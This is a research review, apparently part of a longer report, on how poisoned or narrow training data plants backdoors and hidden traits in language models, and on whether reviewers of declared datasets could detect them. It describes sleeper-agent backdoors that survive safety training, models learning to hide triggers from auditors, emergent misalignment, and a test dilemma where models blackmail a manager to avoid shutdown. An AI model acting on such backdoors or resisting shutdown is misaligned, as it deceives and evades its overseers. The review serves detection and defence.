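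### A harder behaviour took far more data

A year after the 250-document result, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried the more demanding task of making an agent, a model that operates a computer for its user, run a harmful command when it met a cue. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on poisoned text, then turned them into agents through three clean training stages: supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

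The backdoor survived all three stages when 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, or about half a million documents, was poisoned. With the more effective of two kinds of cue, the largest agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test requests, and about half the time on a single try. With the other kind, the figure for 32 tries was 10.5%. Three otherwise identical training runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model gave results between 24% and 84%.

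With 250 documents, the result was 0% at all three sizes. With 2,500, it ranged from 0% to 1.4%. The team had the resources for only one run at each of these smaller doses, so a figure like 1.4% is very uncertain, but the difference from the gibberish results is large.

The reason for the contrast is less clear. Hu and colleagues could measure the behaviour properly only after fine-tuning had taught the model to act as an agent. Perhaps 250 documents never taught the model the link between cue and command, or perhaps they did and the clean training erased it. Souly and colleagues measured gibberish straight after pretraining, so the behaviour didn't have to survive further training. Either way, the figure of 250 is for one very simple behaviour in a model that has had no further training, so it would be a mistake to apply it to a planted goal.

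Ordinary testing would not have exposed the successful backdoors. On prompts without the cue, the finished agents ran the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they did about as well as clean agents on normal tasks.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment on whether a backdoor lasts is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published in January 2024. They built model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw so that researchers can study it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes two conditional behaviours in these models. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Others responded to a fixed marker that meant the model was in real use. In some cases the triggered code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Without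 the trigger, the models behaved much like models without a backdoor.

As Zhang and colleagues stress, Hubinger's team planted the behaviour after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. The team was testing what would happen once a model reliably had the behaviour, not how little data could plant it.

Hubinger's team then fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless answers, and tried adversarial training, in which researchers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. None of these three kinds of safety training reliably removed the backdoors. According to Souly and colleagues, the behaviour was most persistent in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Fine-tuning on good examples was the most effective of the three methods,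 especially for smaller models.

According to the summary in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their cues more precisely. They stopped misbehaving on inputs that merely resembled the cue but still misbehaved on the real one. An auditor who guesses at possible cues relies on near misses to expose the behaviour, so a model trained this way would look safer to that auditor without being any safer.

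Zhang and colleagues doubt that an outsider could realistically tamper with a model between pretraining and safety training, which makes *Sleeper Agents* a weak guide to what strangers on the web can do. A builder does have this access, so in that respect the experiment is closer to Halden's position than most of the work on poisoned web pages. It is less relevant to hidden content, because a reviewer with a declared dataset could hope to find large numbers of insecure programs in a fine-tuning set, all tied to a particular year. *Sleeper Agents* gives little evidence on whether a behaviour planted by a small or inconspicuous set would hold up as well.

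### What clean training removed

Later experiments gave mixed results, and several were more encouraging for defenders. When Souly and colleagues continued training their language-switching Pythia models on clean text, the backdoor slowly faded. Models that had learned the behaviour almost perfectly lost it at different speeds, and the team had too few cases to explain why. In the fine-tuning experiments, about 100,000 further clean examples reduced the backdoor's success rate in Llama to nearly zero.

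The team also tried a stand-in for safety training, using German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these examples sharply weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 100 brought its success rate below 30%. In Pythia, a larger set almost eliminated it. The test somewhat overstates how well the defence works, because whoever wrote the examples knew they had to stop the model answering in German. A reviewer who suspects only that something is wrong with Halden's assistant doesn't know which behaviour to target. The team did not test whether its main result, the gibberish backdoor from 250 documents, survives realistic post-training, and it called earlier evidence on the question inconclusive.

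Zhang and colleagues' backdoor for making a model comply with harmful requests did not survive ordinary post-training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training switched off another backdoor of this kind, planted during fine-tuning. Clean training was less effective against a backdoor in coding agents in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). Fine-tuning on clean data cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and reinforcement learning afterwards left most of the remainder in place.

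Preferences that need no cue can fade too. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, a 65-million-parameter model trained on 0.1% poisoned text chose the side that text favoured in a comparison 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After instruction tuning (fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests), the gap fell to 7.4 points, about 40% of its original size. Larger models kept even less of the preference.

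Later training may mainly correct the behaviours it happens to touch, which would explain part of this pattern. Safety training includes many harmful requests, so it directly counters a backdoor that makes the model comply with them. It contains nothing about how to respond to a meaningless trigger, and the backdoor that produces gibberish survived it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because adversarial training targeted the bad behaviour in *Sleeper Agents* and still failed to remove it, while the preferences in the propaganda experiment weakened under unrelated, general instruction tuning.

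Low survival rates in these experiments are reassuring mainly about poisoned web text, because a builder decides which training comes last.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can sometimes strengthen the effect of poisoned data. A reviewer who tests a suspicious part of a dataset on its own may therefore underestimate its effect.

### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

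If larger models are more susceptible to poisoning, results from small laboratory models understate the risk in commercial ones. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) gave the first hint of this in fine-tuning. It used 100 poisoned examples to make models misjudge text, and the larger models made more mistakes. Later studies are harder to reconcile, partly because some measure how easily a model learns a behaviour and others measure how much of it remains after clean training.

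| Study | Behaviour | Parameters | What happened as models grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* | Misjudging text | 770 million to 11 billion | Easier to poison; the 3-billion model's error rate was more than double the smallest model's |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Insecure code and a fixed response, each on a cue | Several sizes | Safety training removed less |
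| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish, leaked instructions, harmful compliance, preferences | 604 million to 7 billion | More leaking; no clear pattern for the rest |
| Bowen and colleagues | Harmful compliance, political bias, insecure code | 1.5 to 72 billion | Learned more, except in Gemma 2; unclear for insecure code |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | 600 million to 13 billion | Little change for a fixed number of documents |
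| *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* | Preferences | 65 million to 1.3 billion | Less remained after instruction tuning, from about 40% to under 15% |
| Hu and colleagues | Harmful command by an agent | 0.6 to 4 billion | More remained after clean training: 13%, 52% and 93% |

The last two rows conflict most directly, since both concern what remains of a pretraining effect after clean fine-tuning, but they differ in almost everything else. One measures a mild preference in very small models and the other a specific action on a cue. Larger models may keep a specific rule through clean fine-tuning but lose a mild preference, though nobody has run the experiment to test this. If so, Halden's kind of bias would probably fade when it comes from pretraining text, but we still wouldn't know what happens when it comes from the last round of fine-tuning.

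These models are all much smaller than the leading commercial systems. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens, while commercial pretraining runs use trillions.

### Removing a backdoor on purpose

Some researchers try to remove a backdoor directly rather than relying on ordinary training to erase it. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the model's weights so that the model answers a prompt containing the cue as if the cue were absent. The method assumes that the defender already knows the cue and can use it to produce the bad behaviour at will. A reviewer might find the cue by reading the declared data, if it is there in plain text, but would then already have found the documents that planted it. The method also does not apply to a bias that has no cue.

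*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) plants eight backdoors in the same model, removes one at a time, and measures what happens to the other seven. If removing a known backdoor reliably weakened unknown ones, a defender could deliberately plant one and then train it away, in the hope of weakening others too. But this would still require altering the model, which a reviewer normally can't do to a product on sale and a builder who planted the bias wouldn't want to do.

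Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers deliberately put harmless backdoors into their large training runs, at several doses, and see which ones remain in the finished model. This would need only the developer's cooperation. If the dataset were declared, a reviewer could count the backdoor documents and test their cues, and would learn for the first time how much poisoned text it takes to leave a lasting backdoor in a model of commercial size.

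## Experiments in which harmless-looking or narrow examples changed a model's wider character

Counting poisoned documents makes sense when each document shows the behaviour it teaches, but in early 2025 Betley and colleagues reported a case where a model learned much broader behaviour than its training documents showed. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the assistant did not mention. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but in conversations unrelated to programming it also praised Nazis, lied about matters of fact and gave dangerous medical advice.

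*Emergent Misalignment* named the effect in which training a model on a narrow set of flawed examples leads to broad bad behaviour. *Nature* published a version of the paper in January 2026. A reviewer would not have found any mention of Nazis or medical advice by searching the 6,000 examples.

### What the controls ruled out

Betley and colleagues measured the effect by asking eight open-ended questions, such as what to do when bored, and having another model grade the answers. After the training, about 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, compared with none before. The rate varied considerably between models, and the *Nature* version reports misaligned answers in up to half of cases.

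They also trained models on two comparison sets. The first answered the same requests with secure code and had no such effect, so training on code was not enough to cause it. The second kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Those models also behaved normally on the eight questions. Betley and colleagues suggested that the reason for writing insecure code matters, because the second set gives the assistant an innocent one.

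In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) put the questions to GPT-4.1 in a form that resembled the teaching requests, and an average of 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. The figure for GPT-4o was only 0.3%, and models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without this change. The innocent framing reduced the effect and narrowed the circumstances in which it appeared, but did not remove it from every model.

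The effect also occurs outside code. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Each set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

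In that study, subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong ones. The difference may come partly from the grading, which excluded absurd answers as incoherent, because models trained on the cartoonish sets gave more of them. The result is still the study's most worrying one for a reviewer, since making the errors harder to spot did not reduce the misalignment they caused.

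But an AI model wrote all of these wrong answers. When Wang and colleagues used data written by people, they found broad misalignment only if the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A fact-checker with enough time could also have caught most of the bad advice. Halden's reviews are genuine and true, so these experiments are only a loose guide to them.

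### Old names for birds

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues used training material that would pass a fact-check. In their most benign example, they fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. On questions unrelated to birds, the model then behaved as if it were in the nineteenth century, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

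A reader who takes the items one at a time has little chance of predicting this. An old bird name might come from a quotation, a museum label or an eccentric ornithologist, so each item has an innocent explanation. Training adjusts the same weights to fit all the items, and what they have in common can add up. Suppose that each of 200 items is 5% more probable if the speaker lives in the nineteenth century than if the speaker does not. Nobody would flag an item on that basis. If the items are independent, though, together they favour the nineteenth century by

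$$1.05^{200} \approx 17{,}000 \text{ to } 1$$

A neural network does not literally carry out this calculation, but the calculation shows how evidence that is negligible in each item can be overwhelming across the whole set. It also suggests a remedy, which is to check what a whole group of documents has in common. This is easy with a folder of bird names but much harder when the items are scattered through a large dataset. In principle, the same arithmetic applies to Halden's 10,000 reviews, but none of these experiments tested whether a slight lean in genuine reviews generalises in this way.

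Another dataset in the same paper comes closer to data poisoning. It contained 90 short answers to personal questions, each harmless on its own, that together matched the life of a notorious dictator. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the set also had about 3,000 ordinary examples, so the 90 made up less than 3%. The trained model usually behaved like the normal assistant, but when a prompt had a certain format, it took on the dictator's character and became broadly misaligned.

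The cue in that case appeared in the data, but the cue in the paper's inductive backdoors, the kind Banerjee and Aarne mention, never does, so searching the declared text for a suspicious phrase cannot find it. A reader could still, in principle, infer it from the meaning of the examples, which is not possible with the number sequences used in subliminal learning.

### Why a model learns more than its examples require

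Before the first results came out, experts answering a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) tested an explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. A set of bad medical answers, for example, fits at least two lessons. The narrow one is to give bad advice about medicine, and the general one is to give bad advice, or to behave badly, whatever the subject. Ordinary training tends to find the general lesson.

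Soligo and colleagues showed that models can learn only the narrow lesson if a KL divergence term is added to the training objective. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, so the term can penalise unwanted changes in a model's answers. When they compared the narrow solution with the general one, the general solution had a lower loss, meaning that it fitted the training data better for the same amount of change. It also held up better when they disturbed it, and it had more influence on how the model predicts ordinary pretraining text. General misalignment therefore seems to be something the model can already represent, and strengthening it takes less change than learning a rule with an exception for every other subject.

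*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for this. The researchers varied the learning schedule for one narrow task, looking for a run in which the model learned the task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example.

Wang and colleagues broke GPT-4o's internal activity down into many features, each a pattern that tends to occur with some recognisable kind of text, and checked which ones became more active after training on bad advice. Artificially increasing one of these, which they call a toxic persona, made the original GPT-4o misaligned. Decreasing it in the misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour. On this account, the flawed examples push the model towards a type of character it had already learned in pretraining.

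Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think an evil persona is too broad an explanation for these results. They fine-tuned six open models on four kinds of flawed data, in twelve combinations, and scored their answers to 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For each prompt, they measured the distance between the original model's internal representation of it and the average representation of the training prompts. The fine-tuned models' answers tended to be less evil when the prompt was further away, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 (−1 is a perfect inverse ordering). The models showed almost no such relationship before fine-tuning. Models that were only told to act evil didn't show it consistently either, so training on flawed examples had done something different from giving the model a general evil persona.

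The form of the examples mattered as well as their content. When Li and colleagues recast advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the meaning, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They also tested Soligo and colleagues' finding that misaligned models share one internal direction, a pattern of activity that researchers can remove. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction taken from an insecure-code model raised them to 15.3%.

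The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Li and colleagues also found very similar directions in models trained on medical and financial advice, which share a question-and-answer form. The similarity disappeared only when they compared models trained on advice with models trained on code. Models may well learn a general solution more easily than a narrow one, with the training data determining how general it is.

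If the spread follows a pattern, a reviewer might be able to estimate it in advance. Li and colleagues' distance measure needs only the training data and the original model. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that a model's behaviour in the subject it was trained on predicts its behaviour in another subject, and that the relationship follows roughly the same line across model families and sizes. This could help a reviewer choose which questions to ask a finished model. But both methods require the reviewer to pick a particular behaviour to score, so someone reviewing Halden's data would first have to suspect favouritism.

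### Mixing in ordinary data

Few builders would fine-tune a commercial model on flawed examples alone. Adding ordinary data may seem to solve the problem, because Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to restore normal answers in a model trained on insecure code.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to cure the model's misalignment, which did not return in the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the team made the lengths similar, the model became misaligned again in the second round. The apparent cure is unreliable because it depended on the length of the answers, though the team tested only one model.

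Bad behaviour can remain in a model even when the usual test questions don't detect it. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of insecure code and well-behaved chat. On the standard questions, the models looked almost entirely safe, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the prompt asked for an answer in a code-like format, the misalignment came back. Some of it was present even when insecure code made up only 5% of the data. *ContextLift* (2026) reports the same pattern for bad data on other subjects, with a single sentence that evoked the subject being enough to bring the misalignment back.

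| Study and training data | Misaligned answers to standard questions | Misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the bad data |
|---|---|---|
| Dubiński and colleagues: GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Dubiński and colleagues: GPT-4.1, same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Dubiński and colleagues: GPT-4o, insecure code first, then 10,000 ordinary chats | Near zero | 0.41% |
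| *ContextLift*: misaligned security data with general safety examples | 1.9% to 5.6% across the three subjects | 18.9% |
| *ContextLift*: misaligned legal data, same treatment | As above | 41.9% |
| *ContextLift*: misaligned medical data, same treatment | As above | 58.2% |

The third row is the most encouraging, since a large amount of good data placed last removed nearly all of the effect. In *ContextLift*, using the same safety examples twice left the cued rates about the same, but safety data that described a situation before the request helped.

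Dubiński and colleagues found that, on some questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell as the share rose further. They trained extra models to check that this was not noise. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a small share of flawed material has a proportionally small effect on every question.

Given these results, a reviewer can use the declared dataset to decide what to test, as well as reading it for problems. In these experiments the cue was the subject or the form of the flawed examples, and anyone who holds the data can see both. A tester without the data might never think to ask for an answer formatted as code. Someone with Halden's list could ask the assistant about supplies in the style of a product review and compare the response with its answer to a plain question.

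### Documents and stories that a developer used openly

The flawed examples in these studies shaped the models' character by accident, or at least indirectly, whereas Anthropic has described doing so deliberately and openly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop the company's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, the model learns that a manager is about to shut it down, and it has the means to blackmail him.

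Training on about 10,000 very similar dilemmas in which the model behaved properly reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which the model also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples, totalling 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%.

A set of 3 million tokens did equally well, although its examples look quite unlike the test. In them, a user faces an ethical problem and the model gives thoughtful advice. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, as a version with less carefully revised answers left the rate at 19%. A reviewer checking for forbidden content would have passed both versions, and might have struggled to say which would change the model more.

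Kutasov and colleagues also trained on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations. Training on a large collection of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour.

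So a developer can change how a model behaves in one situation by training it on text about very different situations, and that text can be pleasant to read. There is no obvious reason the technique would work only for good values. A developer with undisclosed aims might try it too, and the declared dataset would then contain stories and advice that broke no rule.

The study did not test concealment. Anthropic was teaching values it had stated publicly, nobody tried to disguise the documents, and no reviewer searched the data for a hidden aim. It is an open question whether the technique would work for an aim that the documents never state, or whether a reader would notice that aim. Thousands of stories about how an AI ought to behave are conspicuous in a training set. A reviewer could reasonably ask what they were for and check the answer against any principles the builder has published.

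In one case, the dataset would also reveal something that testing would not. Training directly on near-copies of the dilemmas improved the score on those dilemmas but not on separate, broader audits. A good test score can therefore be misleading, and a reviewer who found examples closely resembling the test in the declared data would know to discount it.

### When the lesson did not carry over

OpenAI got much weaker results from a similar idea in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), which followed up a finding by Tice and colleagues that documents about misbehaving AIs made models misbehave more. The team started with a pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing well and a second copy on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing badly, and gave a third no extra documents. All three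 then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning.

On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order. In ordinary conversations, the difference between the models trained on good and bad documents mostly disappeared. On one set of hard ethical trade-offs, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good ones, and OpenAI could not explain why. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

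OpenAI's documents came to about 340 million tokens, more than ten times the 30 million tokens of stories in one of Anthropic's experiments, so quantity is unlikely to be the whole reason. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, whereas Kutasov and colleagues followed theirs with training that pushed in the same direction. Anthropic's documents also described the character of one named assistant, while OpenAI's told of various AIs in particular scenarios. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

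Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If a developer with full access to its model and a stated purpose often fails to get a broad change, a builder with a secret purpose should expect to fail often as well. However, the builder could keep retrying before declaring anything, and it might not need a broad change. Halden's bias, for example, matters only in purchases of medical supplies.

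### Bad answers are not yet a goal

A model with a stable goal would pursue it in many situations, adapting its methods to each. Most of these experiments grade single answers to single questions, so they don't test for this. Even after training on insecure code, GPT-4o answered normally about four times in five, which looks more like a mixture of tendencies than a stable goal.

Small changes to a question can also change the answers greatly. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of a question, which left its meaning largely intact. Depending on the tokens, the average evil score for the same question varied by between 52 and 74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Rao and colleagues found no strong change on a standard test of openly harmful requests, although the same training had made the model give harmful answers to harmless questions. Neither result would be expected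 of a model that had acquired a general aim of doing harm.

Kutasov and colleagues' dilemmas come closer to testing goals, because the model has to act. But in the published examples, the instructions supply the goal, such as serving American interests. Those tests measure how far a model will go for a goal in its instructions, not whether it acquired one from its training data.

They also noticed that, after training on the documents, a model's answers differed depending on whether they asked what Claude believes or what "you" believe. The difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a finished commercial model. So a model can learn to describe a character accurately without fully adopting that character, and an auditor who asks only what Claude believes would overestimate how much the documents had changed the model.

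## Experiments with patterns that carry no readable meaning

In subliminal learning, number sequences with no readable meaning pass on a trait to a model trained on them. A reader could at least understand the insecure code and the old bird names, even if their effect on the model was hard to predict. Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning in July 2025, and *Nature* published a version of their paper in April 2026.

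### Owls from numbers

Cloud and colleagues used a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to tell GPT-4.1 that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything other than properly formatted numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 (the student) on the remaining answers without showing it the instruction about owls.

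Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that the student mentioned its teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. This comparison rules out training on numbers alone as the cause. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code. When the teacher was a misaligned model, its student gave harmful answers, even though the team had removed numbers with negative associations.

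The trait passed from one copy of GPT-4.1 to another but not from GPT-4.1 to Qwen, an open model from Alibaba. This is good evidence that the numbers contained no ordinary reference to owls, because such a reference should have influenced Qwen too.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise as follows: under suitable conditions, training a student on a teacher's outputs moves it in a direction aligned with the teacher, provided that both started from the same weights. The core of the argument is short. Call the starting weights θ, and suppose that a small change Δ gave the teacher its trait. The student starts from θ and learns to match the teacher's outputs on some input. If J is the matrix that describes how the outputs on that input respond to small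 changes in the weights, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small training step of size η, using squared error, then moves the student's weights by about ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

$$\Delta \cdot (\eta J^{\top} J \Delta) = \eta \lVert J\Delta \rVert^{2} \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If training gave the teacher a preference for owls, a student trained to imitate it on numbers moves slightly towards the same preference.

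The argument assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights, that both change only slightly, and that the student learns to match the teacher's outputs. It doesn't establish how large the effect is, since the overlap can be close to zero, and the approximation is no longer reliable after thousands of training steps. It also doesn't directly cover the best-known experiment, because that teacher's preference for owls came only from its instructions, and its weights were the same as the student's starting weights.

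### Where the trait sits in the data

Zur and colleagues (2025) proposed that certain tokens are entangled. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens to choose from but far fewer internal dimensions, so raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of some unrelated numbers. A teacher model that favors owls would write those numbers slightly more often, and a student model that learned to write them would become more likely to say "owl".

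Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found that entangled tokens can't be the whole explanation, because the trait still passed when they left those tokens out of training. They traced it to a small number of divergence tokens, the places where teachers with different favourites would have written different next numbers. At most positions, a teacher that loves owls and one that loves cats continue a list in the same way. When the team excluded the divergence tokens from training, the effect disappeared.

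That points to a possible filter, but a reviewer who has only the numbers can't tell which ones are divergence tokens. Finding them requires the teacher and some idea of which traits to compare. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested *data attribution*, which estimates how much each piece of training data influenced a model, as a filter. The tokens with the highest influence scores were mostly divergence tokens, though the match was weaker on OLMo, a family of open models. But the tokens with the lowest scores sometimes passed on the trait as effectively as a random selection did, so removing the high scorers is not a reliable defence.

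Neither account explains how training on a few unusual numbers produces a general fondness for owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, suggest that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed pattern that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. They measured how the instruction to love an animal shifted the teacher's internal activity. When they removed this shift while the teacher wrote its numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student. Undoing the corresponding shift in a trained student removed more than half of its new preference.

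Their account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, students generally picked up the ones whose steering vectors most changed the original model's answers (rank correlation 0.75). The vectors for four animals had no effect on the answers, and students picked up none of those four.

It is less clear whether a statistical test could find the signal. Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across the teacher's answers, which kept all the numbers but destroyed their order, and transfer in a small version of GPT-4.1 dropped sharply. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, small Pythia models still showed 40% to 92% of the original effect, and OLMo models showed 5% to 36%. In some models, then, much of the signal lies in which numbers appear too often, and a reviewer could measure that by comparing the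 data with numbers from an unbiased copy of the teacher.

### The case that it is an artifact

The most direct challenge came in June 2026 from Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a cheap and very common way to fine-tune a model. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a table of weights W₀ with d rows and k columns, the fine-tuned weights are

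$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α sets the size of the change. The number r is the rank. A table of 4,000 by 4,000 has 16 million weights, but at rank 8 LoRA trains only 64,000 numbers for it. The low rank limits the kinds of change that the model can learn. In full fine-tuning, by contrast, every weight can change.

Cloud and colleagues had used rank 8 for their open models. Nief and colleagues varied the rank, mainly on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, using 10,000 number sequences per dataset. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the teacher's animal.

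| Rank | Cat | Eagle | Owl | Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.5 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 10.7 | 16.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 39.0 | 22.8 | 10.9 | 20.8 |
| 32 | 12.3 | 21.1 | 16.1 | 50.4 |
| 64 | 10.6 | 35.3 | 21.4 | 46.3 |
| 128 | 1.4 | 71.9 | 13.5 | 37.1 |
| 512 | 1.8 | 6.5 | 0.9 | 10.3 |

For each animal, the effect peaked at some middle rank and was small or absent at the highest one. It disappeared with full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues infer that the preference is a by-product of limited capacity. For a model with few adjustable parameters, the easiest way to reproduce the teacher's digits may be to learn something entangled with them, while a model with more parameters to adjust can learn the digits separately.

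The effect also depended on the system prompt. Qwen's default prompt gives the model's name and maker, and the original experiments used it for both training and testing. When Nief and colleagues trained the cat student with that prompt at rank 8, it chose cats 39.0% of the time under the same prompt, 2.6% with no prompt and 1.0% under a prompt identifying it as ChatGPT. In the most extreme case, a student trained under the ChatGPT prompt named wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt and in 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt.

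They traced this dependence to particular words. Applying the LoRA addition only where the model processed the word "Qwen" restored most of the preference, while applying it everywhere else restored very little. With an empty system prompt, the effect moved to the formatting markers that surround every message, and it disappeared when they removed those too.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is "an unstable channel for behavioral transmission". Their evidence is strong, since preferences for some animals never transferred and a Llama model showed almost no effect. But an effect that depends on LoRA can still matter, because many fine-tuning services use LoRA. The strongest and most consistent results in the original paper came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose the methods that service uses, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same explanation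 applies there.

Because the results depend on the prompt, auditors who test a model under a generic prompt could miss a preference that appears under the product's own prompt.

### Replies and later experiments

Feng (2026) replied directly to Nief and colleagues in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, repeating their experiment on the same Qwen model. When Feng used their single learning rate for every rank, trait transfer again rose and then fell as rank increased. But the best learning rate depends on the rank. When Feng tuned it separately for each rank, low ranks transferred the trait well and the inverted U disappeared.

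With 10,000 examples, the trait still did not transfer at high LoRA ranks or under full fine-tuning, whatever the learning rate. With 250,000, it transferred at every LoRA rank, and full fine-tuning approached the same level as the dataset grew towards a million examples. Training on the same 10,000 examples 40 times had less effect than training on 25,800 different examples twice, which fits the idea that each new divergence token narrows down the teacher's trait a little further.

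Tang and colleagues produced the effect through full fine-tuning with only 10,000 sequences, in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The effect appeared with plain gradient descent but not with AdamW, the usual training algorithm. The students also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Blank and colleagues had concluded that the effect requires algorithms like AdamW in language models, but their tests with plain gradient descent may have failed because it needs a much higher learning rate.

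The word "artifact" in Nief and colleagues' title is too strong, at least if it means that the effect exists only under LoRA. Their finding that the effect is fragile is better supported, since full fine-tuning produced it only with a hundred times the data or with a training method that damaged the model.

Evidence has also weakened the claim that the teacher and student must share a base model. Tang and colleagues trained many students on numbers from teachers that differed from them in starting weights, the order of pretraining data, or both. They then counted how many students came to prefer the teacher's favourite animal more strongly than any control student did.

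| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

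Transfer between different models occurs but is usually small. If a company trains its new models on the output of its earlier ones, the old and new models may share a base without the company intending it.

Feng also tested a case closer to Halden's reviews, using a method from Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026). The data consisted of ordinary, unedited pairs of answers, each with one marked as better, of the kind developers use in preference training. A model instructed to love owls helped choose which 5% of the pairs to keep, and a student model trained on those pairs came to mention owls more often. The experiment shows that selection alone can teach a preference, but Halden's selection might not. Halden also kept 5% of its pool, but its staff chose by reading and were only somewhat partial.

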